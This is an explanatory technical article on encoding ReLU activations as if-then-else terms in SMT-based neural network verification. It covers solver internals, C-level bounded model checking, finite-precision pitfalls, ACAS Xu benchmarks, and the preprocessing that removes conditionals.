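# Encoding ReLU activations as if-then-else expressions in SMT-based neural network verification, and why it is costly

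## Background: ReLU networks, verification queries and SMT solvers

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range. One way to do this is to write the network and the requirement as a single logical formula and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers or other data has a solution. Most of a network is multiplication by constants and addition, which such solvers handle well. The activation function, a small nonlinear step that follows each sum, is harder for them. In many networks it is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero for a negative input and returns any other input unchanged. The obvious way to encode a ReLU is as an if-then-else expression. The resulting formula grows only in proportion to the network, but the work of solving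 it can grow exponentially, because each conditional has two branches and the solver may have to consider a great many combinations of them.

### Neurons, layers and phases

A neuron takes some numbers x₁, …, xₘ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias:

u = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b

It then applies its activation function to u. For a ReLU the output is max(0, u). The graph of this function has two straight pieces, and the phase of a ReLU is the piece it is on: active if the output equals u, inactive if the output is zero. (At u = 0 the pieces meet, so it does no harm to count zero as active.)

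A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b computes ReLU(Wx + b) for input x, applying the ReLU to each entry separately. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and the last layer usually has no ReLU. Verification starts after training, so the weights and biases are constants. The unknowns are the network's inputs and the values computed from them.

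Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a network small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

With two ReLUs there are four ways to choose the phases:

| ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 3x₁ + x₂ |
| active | inactive | 2x₁ − 3x₂ |
| inactive | active | x₁ + 4x₂ |
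| inactive | inactive | 0 |

Every output in the table is an affine function of the inputs, meaning a linear function plus a constant (here the constant happens to be zero). Depth does not change this. Once the phase of a ReLU is fixed, the ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0, so a whole layer of them becomes a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. A network with two hidden layers is then

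f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

which multiplies out to one matrix times x plus one constant vector. The phases also bring conditions with them, u ≥ 0 for an active ReLU and u < 0 for an inactive one. With the earlier phases fixed, each condition is a linear inequality in x. So an activation pattern, a choice of phase for every ReLU in the network, reduces the whole problem to linear inequalities, and those are easy. The trouble is that nobody knows in advance which patterns matter.

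### The verification query

Most properties that people verify have the form "for all x in H, f(x) lies in G", where H is a region of inputs and G is the set of acceptable outputs. An SMT solver cannot try every x, since there are infinitely many, but it can search for a single solution. The standard approach is therefore to assert the assumptions together with the negation of the conclusion, which Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025) teach in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* as a general recipe for proving that a conclusion follows from assumptions. For a network, this means asking for an x in H with f(x) outside G.

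The solver's answers can therefore seem reversed at first. "Satisfiable" (sat) means that the solver has found a counterexample, so the property is false, while "unsatisfiable" (unsat) means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved. The annual competition for network verifiers uses the same convention. Under its rules, set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a specification file describes the counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that this description is unsatisfiable.

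The best-known property is robustness around one input. Take an image c that a classifier labels correctly as class k, and let every pixel move by at most ε. The region H is then a box, described by two linear inequalities per pixel:

cᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε

G is the set of outputs in which class k has the highest score. An output is outside G if some other class scores at least as high as k, so the negation is an "or" over all the other classes. The complete query consists of the box, the network's equations and that "or".

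For the two-ReLU network, the query can be satisfiable or unsatisfiable depending on ε. Suppose the output must never fall below 2.7, and take the centre c = (0.75, 0.5), where the output is 2.75. With ε = 0.01 the query is unsatisfiable. In that box the second ReLU is always active, so the output is the larger of 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 4x₂. Both expressions rise with each input, so the minimum is at the lower corner (0.74, 0.49), where the output is 2.71. With ε = 0.02 the query is satisfiable because the output at the corner (0.73, 0.48) is 2.67. A person can work this out by hand for two ReLUs, but hundreds require a search.

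### How an SMT solver searches

An atom is a formula with no logical connectives inside it, such as x > 0. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is several literals joined by "or". Most SMT solvers divide the labour between two components. A SAT engine, which knows only about true and false, treats each atom as an opaque letter and chooses truth values that make the formula come out true. A theory solver, which knows arithmetic, then checks whether the chosen atoms can all hold together. This arrangement goes by the name DPLL(T), after an older SAT procedure and a theory T, and most modern solvers follow it, according to *LLM2SMT* (2026), a paper on building an SMT solver without human-written code. (The name CDCL(T) refers to essentially the same loop with a newer SAT engine.)

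Take the formula (x > 0) or (x < 0), which holds whenever x is not zero. Write p for x > 0 and q for x < 0. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The SAT engine receives "p or q" and makes both letters true. As far as propositional logic goes, this is fine.
2. The theory solver receives the constraints x > 0 and x < 0 and finds that no number satisfies both.
3. The theory solver returns p and q as the conflicting atoms, and the solver adds the clause "not p or not q" to the formula.

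The new clause is a theory lemma, a clause that is true for arithmetic reasons regardless of the rest of the formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a paper on checking solvers' answers, uses this same lemma as its example. In the next round the SAT engine must make p or q false. If it keeps p true and makes q false, the theory solver gets x > 0 and x ≥ 0, finds a value such as x = 1, and the answer is sat. If the original formula had been "p and q", the lemma would have left the SAT engine with no possible assignment, and the answer would have been unsat.

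For linear constraints over the reals, the theory solver normally runs the simplex method. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes simplex as keeping a current value and lower and upper bounds for every variable, along with equations that relate the variables. If a value is outside its bounds, the method adjusts another variable in the same equation to bring it back. This may push other values out of bounds, so the method repeats the step. It stops with a solution when every value is within its bounds, or with a contradiction when a value is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can be adjusted to correct it.

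Practical solvers refine the loop. The handbook chapter *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2008) describes a simple "offline" version, in which the SAT engine finishes a full assignment before the arithmetic check and starts from scratch after each failure. In the "online" version, the engine resumes its search after a failure and can call the theory solver on a partial assignment. If the partial assignment is already inconsistent, so is every completion of it, and the engine can skip them all.

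Clause learning also makes the SAT engine efficient. When a combination of choices fails, the solver identifies which of them caused the failure and adds a clause that rules out those choices together. It then backtracks to the earliest point at which the new clause would have forced a different choice, often discarding several irrelevant later choices. As long as the solver keeps the clause, it will not repeat that combination in another part of the search.

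For ReLUs, the most important feature of this design is that the theory solver accepts only conjunctions (constraints joined by "and"), so the SAT engine has to settle every "or" first. The weights and biases of a network fit into a conjunction of linear equations, but a ReLU does not, because it is on one piece *or* the other. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no solver design can be expected to handle these choices efficiently in every case.

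### Reals, fixed point and floating point

So far x has been a real number. SMT solvers usually compute with fractions, which keeps sums and products of real numbers exact. This takes at least ten times as long as floating-point computation, according to Katz and colleagues, but it keeps rounding errors out of the proof. The problem is that the computer running the network does round.

Fixed-point numbers are integers with an agreed scale. With six fractional bits, the stored integer n stands for n/64. They suit small devices because integer arithmetic needs less power. An SMT solver represents them as bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits that follow the processor's rules for addition and multiplication, including wrap-around when a result is too big. Those rules can change whether a query is satisfiable. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues ask whether an even number x and some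 y can have the product 1. The query is satisfiable over the reals, with x = 2 and y = ½, but unsatisfiable over 32-bit machine integers, because no even number has a multiplicative inverse modulo a power of two.

This also happens in neural networks. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the two-ReLU network outputs 2.745 in real arithmetic. Sena and colleagues evaluated it with four integer bits and six fractional bits and got about 2.69, which is below the required 2.7. Rounding the two inputs down to multiples of 1/64 is enough to explain the drop. The input lies well inside the box of radius 0.01 on which the property is provably true over the reals.

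Floating-point numbers have a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their scale. Machine-learning libraries usually default to the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard. Every operation rounds its result, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and the order in which a program adds up a neuron's inputs can change the output. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect of rounding with SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(|x| + 1). SoftSign never decreases over the reals, but in 32-bit floating point it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and is slightly smaller at a value of x just under three millionths higher.

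According to Manino and colleagues, the difference between real and finite-precision arithmetic invalidates many of the safety proofs that real-valued verifiers produce. They want tools to check the code that actually runs, which bounded model checkers can do by translating all executions of a program up to a fixed length into one formula. Most specialised network verifiers instead assume real arithmetic, and the 2026 competition had to compromise. The organisers ran each reported counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly, because any tolerance there would enlarge H and could turn an unsatisfiable query into a satisfiable one. A tool still got its points if the output missed the specification by no more than 10⁻⁴, but such a counterexample did not count against a tool that had answered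 unsat. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a finite-precision computation, so the verdict on counterexamples very close to the boundary depends on the implementation.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence on how ReLUs slow verification comes from one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. They then explored neural networks as a replacement. An array of 45 networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 MB.

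Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two further quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, take a limited set of values and determine which of the 45 networks applies. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 ReLUs in all. This is tiny compared with image classifiers, but the ReLUs still have far too many combinations of phases to check one at a time.

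Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for these networks. The first is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Their solver, Reluplex, proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four; the 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing in total. The second property, that under similar conditions "clear of conflict" is never the *worst*-scored option, was false for 35 networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers report the behaviour as acceptable. A satisfiable query shows that the network violates the property as written, but someone still has to judge whether the property was the right one.

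The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per query, and three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered every query. They proved the property in 139 cases and found it violated in 47, so ACAS Xu is no longer hard for the best specialised verifiers. Ladner and colleagues attribute the top results to methods that compute bounds on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose. These methods differ greatly from giving 300 conditionals to a general-purpose SMT solver.

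## From network code to conditional expressions

A verifier can start from the program that runs a network on a device instead of from the network's equations. Sena and colleagues do this with single-threaded C code. Manino and colleagues produce such code automatically with onnx2c and keras2c, which convert a stored network into plain C. A bounded model checker then translates the C code into a formula. Each ReLU becomes an if-then-else term, written ite(g, s, t), whose value is s when the condition g (the guard) holds and t when it does not.

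Two bounded model checkers for C, CBMC and ESBMC, appear often in this work. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes CBMC, which by default turns the whole program into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva, 2009) presents ESBMC's forerunner, which keeps CBMC's front end unchanged but sends its output to SMT solvers, which can work with numbers and arrays directly.

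### One neuron, from C to SMT-LIB

Take the first neuron of the two-ReLU network, u = 2x₁ − 3x₂, on the box of radius 0.01 around (0.75, 0.5). Its lowest value there is 2(0.74) − 3(0.51) = −0.05 and its highest is 2(0.76) − 3(0.49) = 0.05. Both phases are therefore possible, and the output of the ReLU never exceeds 0.05. The following program asks a model checker to confirm that the output stays at or below 0.06:

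```c
float w[2] = {2, -3};
float x[2];
x[0] = nondet_float();
x[1] = nondet_float();
assume(x[0] >= 0.74 && x[0] <= 0.76);
assume(x[1] >= 0.49 && x[1] <= 0.51);

float u = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
    u = u + w[i] * x[i];

float a = u;
a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
assert(a <= 0.06);
```

The function `nondet_float()` computes nothing. The model checker treats its result as an unknown that may be any value of type float, including the infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). The `assume` lines restrict the unknowns to the region H, and they also exclude NaN, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. The `assert` line states the property. (The exact name of `assume` depends on the tool: `__ESBMC_assume` in ESBMC and `__CPROVER_assume` in CBMC.)

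Mistakes in these lines can be worse than mistakes in the network. Kroening and colleagues warn that an assumption affects only the assertions after it. An `assert` placed too early therefore covers inputs outside the box. If someone swaps the two bounds, no input satisfies the assumption, and the tool reports success without checking anything.

The model checker, CBMC, first replaces the loop with copies of its body, each inside an `if` that tests the loop condition. In this program `i` has a known value in every copy, so CBMC removes the tests and two copies remain. For loops whose length depends on the data, the user has to set a limit, and CBMC can miss a bug that needs more iterations. It can add an unwinding assertion, which fails if the loop could run past the limit. In a feedforward network the layer sizes fix the length of every loop, so CBMC can unroll the code completely, and finding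 no violation within the bound means that the program has none.

Next comes static single assignment form (SSA), in which the program assigns each variable only once. Every assignment in the original code creates a new numbered version of its variable:

```
u1 == 0
u2 == u1 + 2 * x1
u3 == u2 + (-3) * x2
a1 == u3
a2 == (a1 < 0 ? 0 : a1)
```

The renumbering allows assignments to be read as equations. Without it, `a = a < 0 ? 0 : a` would become an equation that holds for every non-negative `a`, and the link to the neuron's input would be lost. Sena and colleagues use the form of the last SSA line to show a ReLU inside ESBMC.

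A programmer could also write the ReLU as `if (a < 0) y = 0; else y = a;`, and the tool would still produce a conditional term. The two branches assign y1 == 0 and y2 == a1. Where they rejoin, the tool adds a third version of y, y3 == ite(g1, y1, y2), with the guard g1 == (a1 < 0). Cordeiro and colleagues show the same construction for an `if` that writes to an array.

The tool collects the equations and assumptions into a formula C and the assertions into a formula P, then uses the solver to check whether C ∧ ¬P is satisfiable. *ESBMC v7.6* (2024), a paper on a later release of the tool, gives the formula for programs in general, in terms of program states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ. The formula requires that s₀ is an initial state, that each later state follows from the previous one by a program step, and that the property fails in at least one state. For the neuron, C contains the box and the five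 SSA equations, and ¬P is a2 > 0.06. Over the reals, C ∧ ¬P is unsatisfiable. If the assertion were `a <= 0.04`, the solver could return x₁ = 0.76 and x₂ = 0.49, where the output is 0.05, and the model checker would turn that solution back into a run of the program, assignment by assignment.

SMT-LIB is the standard input language of SMT solvers. It puts each operator before its arguments, so the ReLU becomes `(ite (>= u 0) u 0)`. With the intermediate sums combined, the complete query is:

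```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.74 x1) (<= x1 0.76)))
(assert (and (<= 0.49 x2) (<= x2 0.51)))
(assert (= u (- (* 2 x1) (* 3 x2))))
(assert (= y (ite (>= u 0) u 0)))
(assert (> y 0.06))
(check-sat)
```

In C, `assert` marks something to prove, but in SMT-LIB it adds a constraint, as `assume` does in C. The property therefore appears in negated form, as y > 0.06.

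Some verifiers write an "or" in place of the conditional. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, a method for re-verifying a network after compression, encode each ReLU as

(u ≥ 0 ∧ y = u) ∨ (u < 0 ∧ y = 0)

This is logically equivalent to y = ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0), because for any u exactly one of the two sign conditions is true, and the equation paired with it gives y the same value as the conditional.

Naming the intermediate values keeps the formula small. The term ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0) contains u twice, and in a deep network u is a sum of earlier ReLU outputs. Writing those outputs out in full would at least double the expression at every layer. With a name for each value, a ReLU needs one equation for its sum and one for its conditional. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, so its formula needs about that many multiplications by constants, along with 300 conditionals.

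### Exactness and the choice of arithmetic

A ReLU returns either its input or zero, without rounding, so the conditional is exact in real, fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. Any mismatch with the deployed network comes from the sums around it. The query above declares its variables as `Real`, so its result applies to the mathematical neuron and does not account for rounding in the C program.

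Cordeiro and colleagues let the user choose between numbers and bit-vectors. Most of their queries, which came from embedded software, ran faster with numbers, but numbers are less accurate because they leave out overflow.

The C expressions `a < 0 ? 0 : a`, `a > 0 ? a : 0` and `fmaxf(a, 0)` all compute a ReLU in floating point, but if `a` is NaN, the first returns NaN and the other two return zero. A verifier that works from source code preserves this difference, which does not arise when the verifier starts from the equation max(0, u).

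### Merging branches or following paths

An if-then-else term merges two runs of the program into one description. *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a program that sets x to 0 if x is negative and to 5 otherwise. If X is the original input, a tool can keep two states, "X < 0 and x = 0" and "X ≥ 0 and x = 5", or a single state in which x = ite(X < 0, 0, 5). Bounded model checking merges this way at every branch and gives the solver one large formula.

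Symbolic execution usually keeps a separate state for each path. It runs the program on unknown inputs and, at each branch, adds the condition or its negation to a list called the path condition. It uses a solver to check which sides of the branch are possible and follows only those. In a ReLU network, a path through the program is an activation pattern.

The two-ReLU network shows the difference. Suppose again that the output must be at least 2.7 on the box of radius 0.01. At the first ReLU both sides are possible. The second ReLU is always active in this box, so symbolic execution drops its inactive side. Two paths are left, and each one leads to a query made up of linear inequalities (together with the box):

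- 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0 and 3x₁ + x₂ < 2.7
- 2x₁ − 3x₂ < 0 and x₁ + 4x₂ < 2.7

Both are unsatisfiable, which proves the property. Neither contains a conditional, so a linear-arithmetic solver can check each one without case splits. A bounded model checker would instead send one query with two conditionals, and the solver would have to work through the cases itself.

Following paths is attractive when a few of them are enough. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translated a small classifier of handwritten digits into a program with one `if` per neuron. They ran it on a given image, recorded the path, and made a single pixel unknown. The solver Z3 then searched for a value that kept the path the same but changed the label. For one image of a 3, turning one pixel black made the network classify it as an 8. Trying the pixels in order took 346 attempts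 to find this pixel. On a fixed path, each output is a linear expression in the pixels, and when the researchers ranked the pixels by their coefficients, the vulnerable one came 21st.

This search takes little computation because it stays within one activation pattern. For the same reason, it cannot prove robustness, since an attack it fails to find may still exist on another path. A proof has to cover every feasible path, and the number of paths can double with each ReLU whose phase is not fixed. *A Lightweight Symbolic Virtual Machine for Solver-Aided Host Languages* (Torlak and Bodik, 2014) describes the trade-off in terms of translation work. Encoding each path separately takes exponential work in general, while merging at every conditional takes polynomial work. But merging loses known values. On a path where a ReLU is inactive, its output is the number 0, so its term drops out of every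 sum in the next layer. After merging, the output is a conditional expression that has to stay in all those sums.

Merging can therefore slow a tool down. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that an earlier tool that merged at every opportunity needed more solving time on two of its three test programs. Their method estimates how often later queries will involve the variables that differ between two states, and merges the states only if such queries will be rare. On 96 standard Unix command-line programs, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than previously published results.

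By that criterion, a ReLU is a bad candidate for merging, because its output differs between the two branches and usually feeds every guard in the next layer. Bounded model checkers merge anyway, because a proof that explores each path separately is infeasible when hundreds of phases are undecided. The solver may still end up considering every combination of phases, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out. But because all the combinations are in one formula, a clause learned from one can exclude many others. Separate queries don't share what the solver learns unless the tool carries results from one to the next.

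### Other piecewise functions

The same translation works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. The number of guards depends on the function:

| Function | Conditional form | Guards |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0) | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope α below zero) | ite(u ≥ 0, u, αu) | 1 |
| Step | ite(u ≥ 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Clipped ReLU (ceiling c) | ite(u < 0, 0, ite(u > c, c, u)) | 2 |
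| Hard tanh | ite(u < −1, −1, ite(u > 1, 1, u)) | 2 |
| Max pooling over v₁, …, vₖ | m₁ = v₁, then mᵢ = ite(vᵢ > mᵢ₋₁, vᵢ, mᵢ₋₁) | k − 1 |

Two guards can produce fewer than four cases. In hard tanh, u < −1 and u > 1 cannot both hold, so only three of the four combinations are possible, one for each piece of the graph. The SAT engine initially treats the guards as independent Boolean variables, so either the nesting of the conditionals or a theory lemma must rule out the fourth case.

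Unlike the other functions in the table, the step function jumps at zero. A ReLU's guard can be either u ≥ 0 or u > 0, because both branches give zero at the boundary. For a step function, the choice determines whether the output at zero is 1 or 0, so the formula must use the same comparison as the code.

Conditionals like these also occur in ordinary control software. Kroening and colleagues give an example from the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft. The code limits the throttle with a nested conditional of the same shape as the clipped ReLU, and it limits an accumulated error with two consecutive `if` statements, which amount to a rescaled hard tanh. A software verifier can translate all of these conditionals without special support for neural networks.

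Max pooling replaces a group of values, often a 2 × 2 patch of an image, with the largest. The chain in the table makes one comparison per additional value, so a 2 × 2 patch needs three guards. Average pooling needs none, since an average is a linear function. For verifiers that accept only ReLUs, every continuous function in the table can be rewritten using ReLUs. The maximum of v and w is w + ReLU(v − w), and the clipped ReLU is ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − c). Neither rewrite changes the number of guards.

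The property can also contain comparisons. A robustness property over n classes fixes the winning class k beforehand, so it is enough to assert that score k is greater than each of the other n − 1 scores. These comparisons are plain atoms in the formula and add no if-then-else terms, whereas directly translating code that computes the arg-max (the class with the highest score) would add n − 1 more conditionals. Sena and colleagues also leave out the softmax, a final layer that turns scores into probabilities using exponentials. This does not change the winning class, because the softmax preserves the order of the scores.

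All the forms in the table are exact over the reals. They are also exact in finite precision, as long as the formula rounds where the program does. For example, the leaky ReLU multiplies α by u, and the machine may round the product.

### Smooth activations and lookup tables

Some activation functions have no linear pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape between −1 and 1. ELU returns u for non-negative inputs and eᵘ − 1 for negative ones, so a conditional handles the split but leaves an exponential in one branch. Linear arithmetic has no exponentials, so Sena and colleagues replaced smooth functions with lookup tables, which round the input to one of N stored points and return the value stored for that point.

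The number of points needed follows from how steep the function is. Let λ be a bound on the steepness (a Lipschitz constant), which means that for any two inputs u and v in the interval

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ λ|u − v|

Place N points evenly on an interval of length L, including both ends. Neighbouring points are then L/(N − 1) apart. Rounding moves an input by at most this distance, so the error of the table is at most λL/(N − 1). To keep the error within a tolerance ε, it suffices that λL/(N − 1) ≤ ε, or

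N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25. Beyond ±20 it is practically flat, so one stored value on each side is enough. The interval from −20 to 20 has length 40, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires N ≥ 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 points. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the table's size by about ten. This bound assumes that rounding can move an input by a full gap between points. If the table always rounds to the nearest point, an input moves by at most half a gap, and 501 points are enough.

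A lookup table complicates the formula more than a ReLU does, because it is a function with N flat pieces. Written as nested conditionals, it can need N − 1 guards, while a ReLU needs one. ESBMC can represent the table as an array instead, but the choice between entries remains. The standard rule for arrays is also a conditional: reading position j after a write to position i returns the new value if i = j and the old content otherwise. The solver can postpone these comparisons, but to reason about the output it has to narrow down which entry the neuron reads.

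Sena and colleagues measured the effect of table size in 2021, using ESBMC 6.6.0 and two small networks. One classified iris flowers using tanh. The other recognised vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images using the sigmoid. The tables covered inputs from −6 to 6 in steps of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and outside that range the output was fixed at the function's limiting value. Over 156 verification runs in 8-, 16- and 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic, the outcomes were:

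| Step | Points per table | Proved safe | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 93 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1,201 | 94 | 62 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 12,001 | 90 | 0 | 66 |

Going from the coarse table to the middle one changed only one verdict. The tool no longer found a counterexample for the vowel network and reported the property safe. With the finest table, all 62 queries that had produced a counterexample with the middle table timed out, as did four that had been proved safe. The researchers attribute the timeouts to memory use, on a machine with 128 GB.

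They chose the middle table and ran its counterexamples through an implementation with the true activation functions, which confirmed all of them. This check could not catch violations hidden by the table, because a "safe" verdict comes with no input to re-run. The tolerance ε does not rule out such violations either, because it limits only the error of a single neuron, and the next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up. A sound encoding would let each neuron's output be *any* value within ε of the table entry. An unsatisfiable answer would then also hold for the true function, though some counterexamples might be false alarms.

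For the sigmoid, the finest table was also less accurate than expected from its step size. Fixing the output at 1 beyond u = 6 causes an error of up to about 0.0025, which equals the error bound for a step of 0.01. A finer step could not reduce this worst-case error unless the table also covered a wider range.

Another option is to give the verifier the source code of the mathematical functions. The formula then describes one implementation of the exponential, including its rounding, and is exact for a device that runs that code. Manino and colleagues tried this on 180 benchmark programs that call C's mathematical library, using the source code of MUSL, an open-source C library. The number of programs on which CBMC reached a verdict fell from 169 to 57. Nearly all of the lost verdicts had been wrong, and the number of correct ones hardly changed. ESBMC went from 66 verdicts to 54 because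 it had more code to analyze. Two other verifiers, CPAChecker and PeSCo, returned more verdicts than before, but most of their verdicts were incorrect.

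## What a solver does with an if-then-else term

The arithmetic part of an SMT solver cannot use the line `(assert (= y (ite (>= u 0) u 0)))`. Theory solvers accept only conjunctions, and this line contains a disjunction because y is either u or 0, depending on the sign of u. Kim (2010), in *Efficient SMT Solving for Hardware Model Checking*, describes two solutions: extend the theory solver to accept conditionals, or rewrite the formula until no atom contains one. General-purpose solvers rewrite the formula. The open-source SMT solver cvc5 lets users switch many preprocessing steps on and off, but the paper *cvc5*, by Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, lists the removal of ite terms among the required steps.

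The rewriting applies only to conditionals whose branches are numbers. If P and Q are formulas, ite(g, P, Q) is short for (g ∧ P) ∨ (¬g ∧ Q), which the SAT engine can handle directly. There are two standard ways to turn a conditional with numeric branches into one whose branches are formulas.

### Fresh variables

One way is to give the value of the conditional a name. The solver replaces ite(g, s, t) with a new variable z and adds two constraints:

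- g implies z = s
- ¬g implies z = t

In their handbook chapter, Barrett and colleagues apply this rule repeatedly until no number-valued conditional remains. The new formula is equisatisfiable with the old one, meaning that either both have a solution or neither does, but the two are not equivalent because the new formula has an extra variable, z. Any solution of the old formula fixes the value of z and so extends to a solution of the new one, and deleting z from a solution of the new formula gives a solution of the old one.

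For a ReLU, the two constraints become the clauses

(u < 0) ∨ (z = u)

(u ≥ 0) ∨ (z = 0)

Suppose the SAT engine tries setting u ≥ 0 to true. Only z = u can then make the first clause true, so the engine sets that atom to true too. According to Barbosa and colleagues, cvc5 sends each literal to the theory solver as soon as the SAT engine assigns it. The simplex method then receives u ≥ 0 and z = u, both of which are linear. If the engine tries u < 0 instead, simplex receives u < 0 and z = 0.

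The atoms u ≥ 0 and u < 0 are negations of each other and count as one, so the totals are:

| | One ReLU | N ReLUs | ACAS Xu network (N = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variables | 1 | N | 300 |
| Atoms | 3 | 3N | 900 |
| Clauses | 2 | 2N | 600 |

The equations for the weighted sums come on top of this. Every count is proportional to N.

These clauses are slightly inefficient. When the ReLU is active, the second clause is already true and the atom z = 0 no longer matters. A SAT engine that requires a complete assignment still assigns it a value. If that value is false, the theory solver receives z ≠ 0, which is another "or" (z < 0 or z > 0). Z3 has a setting that avoids this by passing an atom to the theory solver only while it is relevant, and Microsoft's *Tactics Summary*, part of Z3's documentation, lists that as the default.

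### Lifting

The other way adds no variables. It moves the conditional out of the atom and copies the atom into both branches. If P(…) is an atom with a conditional somewhere inside it,

P(ite(g, s, t)) becomes ite(g, P(s), P(t))

The two sides are equivalent. The trouble starts when an atom contains several conditionals, because each lifting step copies all those that remain. Take an output neuron that adds up three ReLUs, and the atom

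2·ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₂) + 3·ReLU(u₃) > 5

Lifting the first conditional gives two atoms with two conditionals each. Lifting the second gives four atoms with one conditional each, and lifting the third gives eight atoms with none:

| u₁ ≥ 0 | u₂ ≥ 0 | u₃ ≥ 0 | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2u₁ − u₂ + 3u₃ > 5 |
| yes | yes | no | 2u₁ − u₂ > 5 |
| yes | no | yes | 2u₁ + 3u₃ > 5 |
| yes | no | no | 2u₁ > 5 |
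| no | yes | yes | −u₂ + 3u₃ > 5 |
| no | yes | no | −u₂ > 5 |
| no | no | yes | 3u₃ > 5 |
| no | no | no | 0 > 5 |

Lifting m conditionals out of one sum produces up to 2^m atoms. A neuron in the second hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network adds up 50 ReLU outputs, so lifting them all would produce 2⁵⁰ atoms, or about 10¹⁵. Nested conditionals produce far fewer atoms. For example, an atom that contains one hard tanh becomes three atoms, one for each piece of its graph.

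The explosion happens only if the ReLU outputs appear in the sum as conditionals. In a bounded model checker's formula, each output already has a name, and each conditional is in its own equation, y = ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0). Lifting the conditional out of that equation gives ite(u ≥ 0, y = u, y = 0), which is what the fresh-variable rule produces if y serves as the new variable. Li and Li write the same constraint by hand as an "or". For networks encoded this way, lifting and the fresh-variable rule differ only if the solver first substitutes the definitions of the outputs back into the sums.

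### What gets lost

Lifting can pay for its copies by exposing contradictions. Suppose a formula requires a ReLU's output to be negative:

ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0) < 0

Lifting turns ite(u ≥ 0, u, 0) < 0 into ite(u ≥ 0, u < 0, 0 < 0). The second branch is false and the first contradicts the guard u ≥ 0, so the preprocessor can replace the whole formula with "false" before the search begins. If the solver instead introduces a fresh variable z for the term, the formula becomes z < 0 together with the two ReLU clauses. The SAT engine tries u ≥ 0, gets z = u, and the theory solver reports a conflict with z < 0. The engine then tries u < 0 and gets z = 0, which also conflicts with z < 0. The solver therefore needs two theory lemmas to establish that one ReLU's output is never negative, and for a sum of many ReLUs the number of lemmas can grow exponentially.

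In 2003 this kind of loss caused a dispute over the design of SMT-LIB. The first draft of the language left out number-valued conditionals because users could replace them with fresh constants "with no substantial loss of structural information". Saxe (2003) disagreed in *if-then-else in SMT-LIB*, a message to the project's mailing list. Consider a formula of the form "p or (… ite(q, s, t) …)". Once p is true, the solver can ignore q. After the replacement, the definition of the fresh constant is a separate top-level constraint with no connection to p, so the solver may spend time deciding q even when p is true. Saxe compared this to the effect of converting an arbitrary Boolean formula into clauses by naming its parts.

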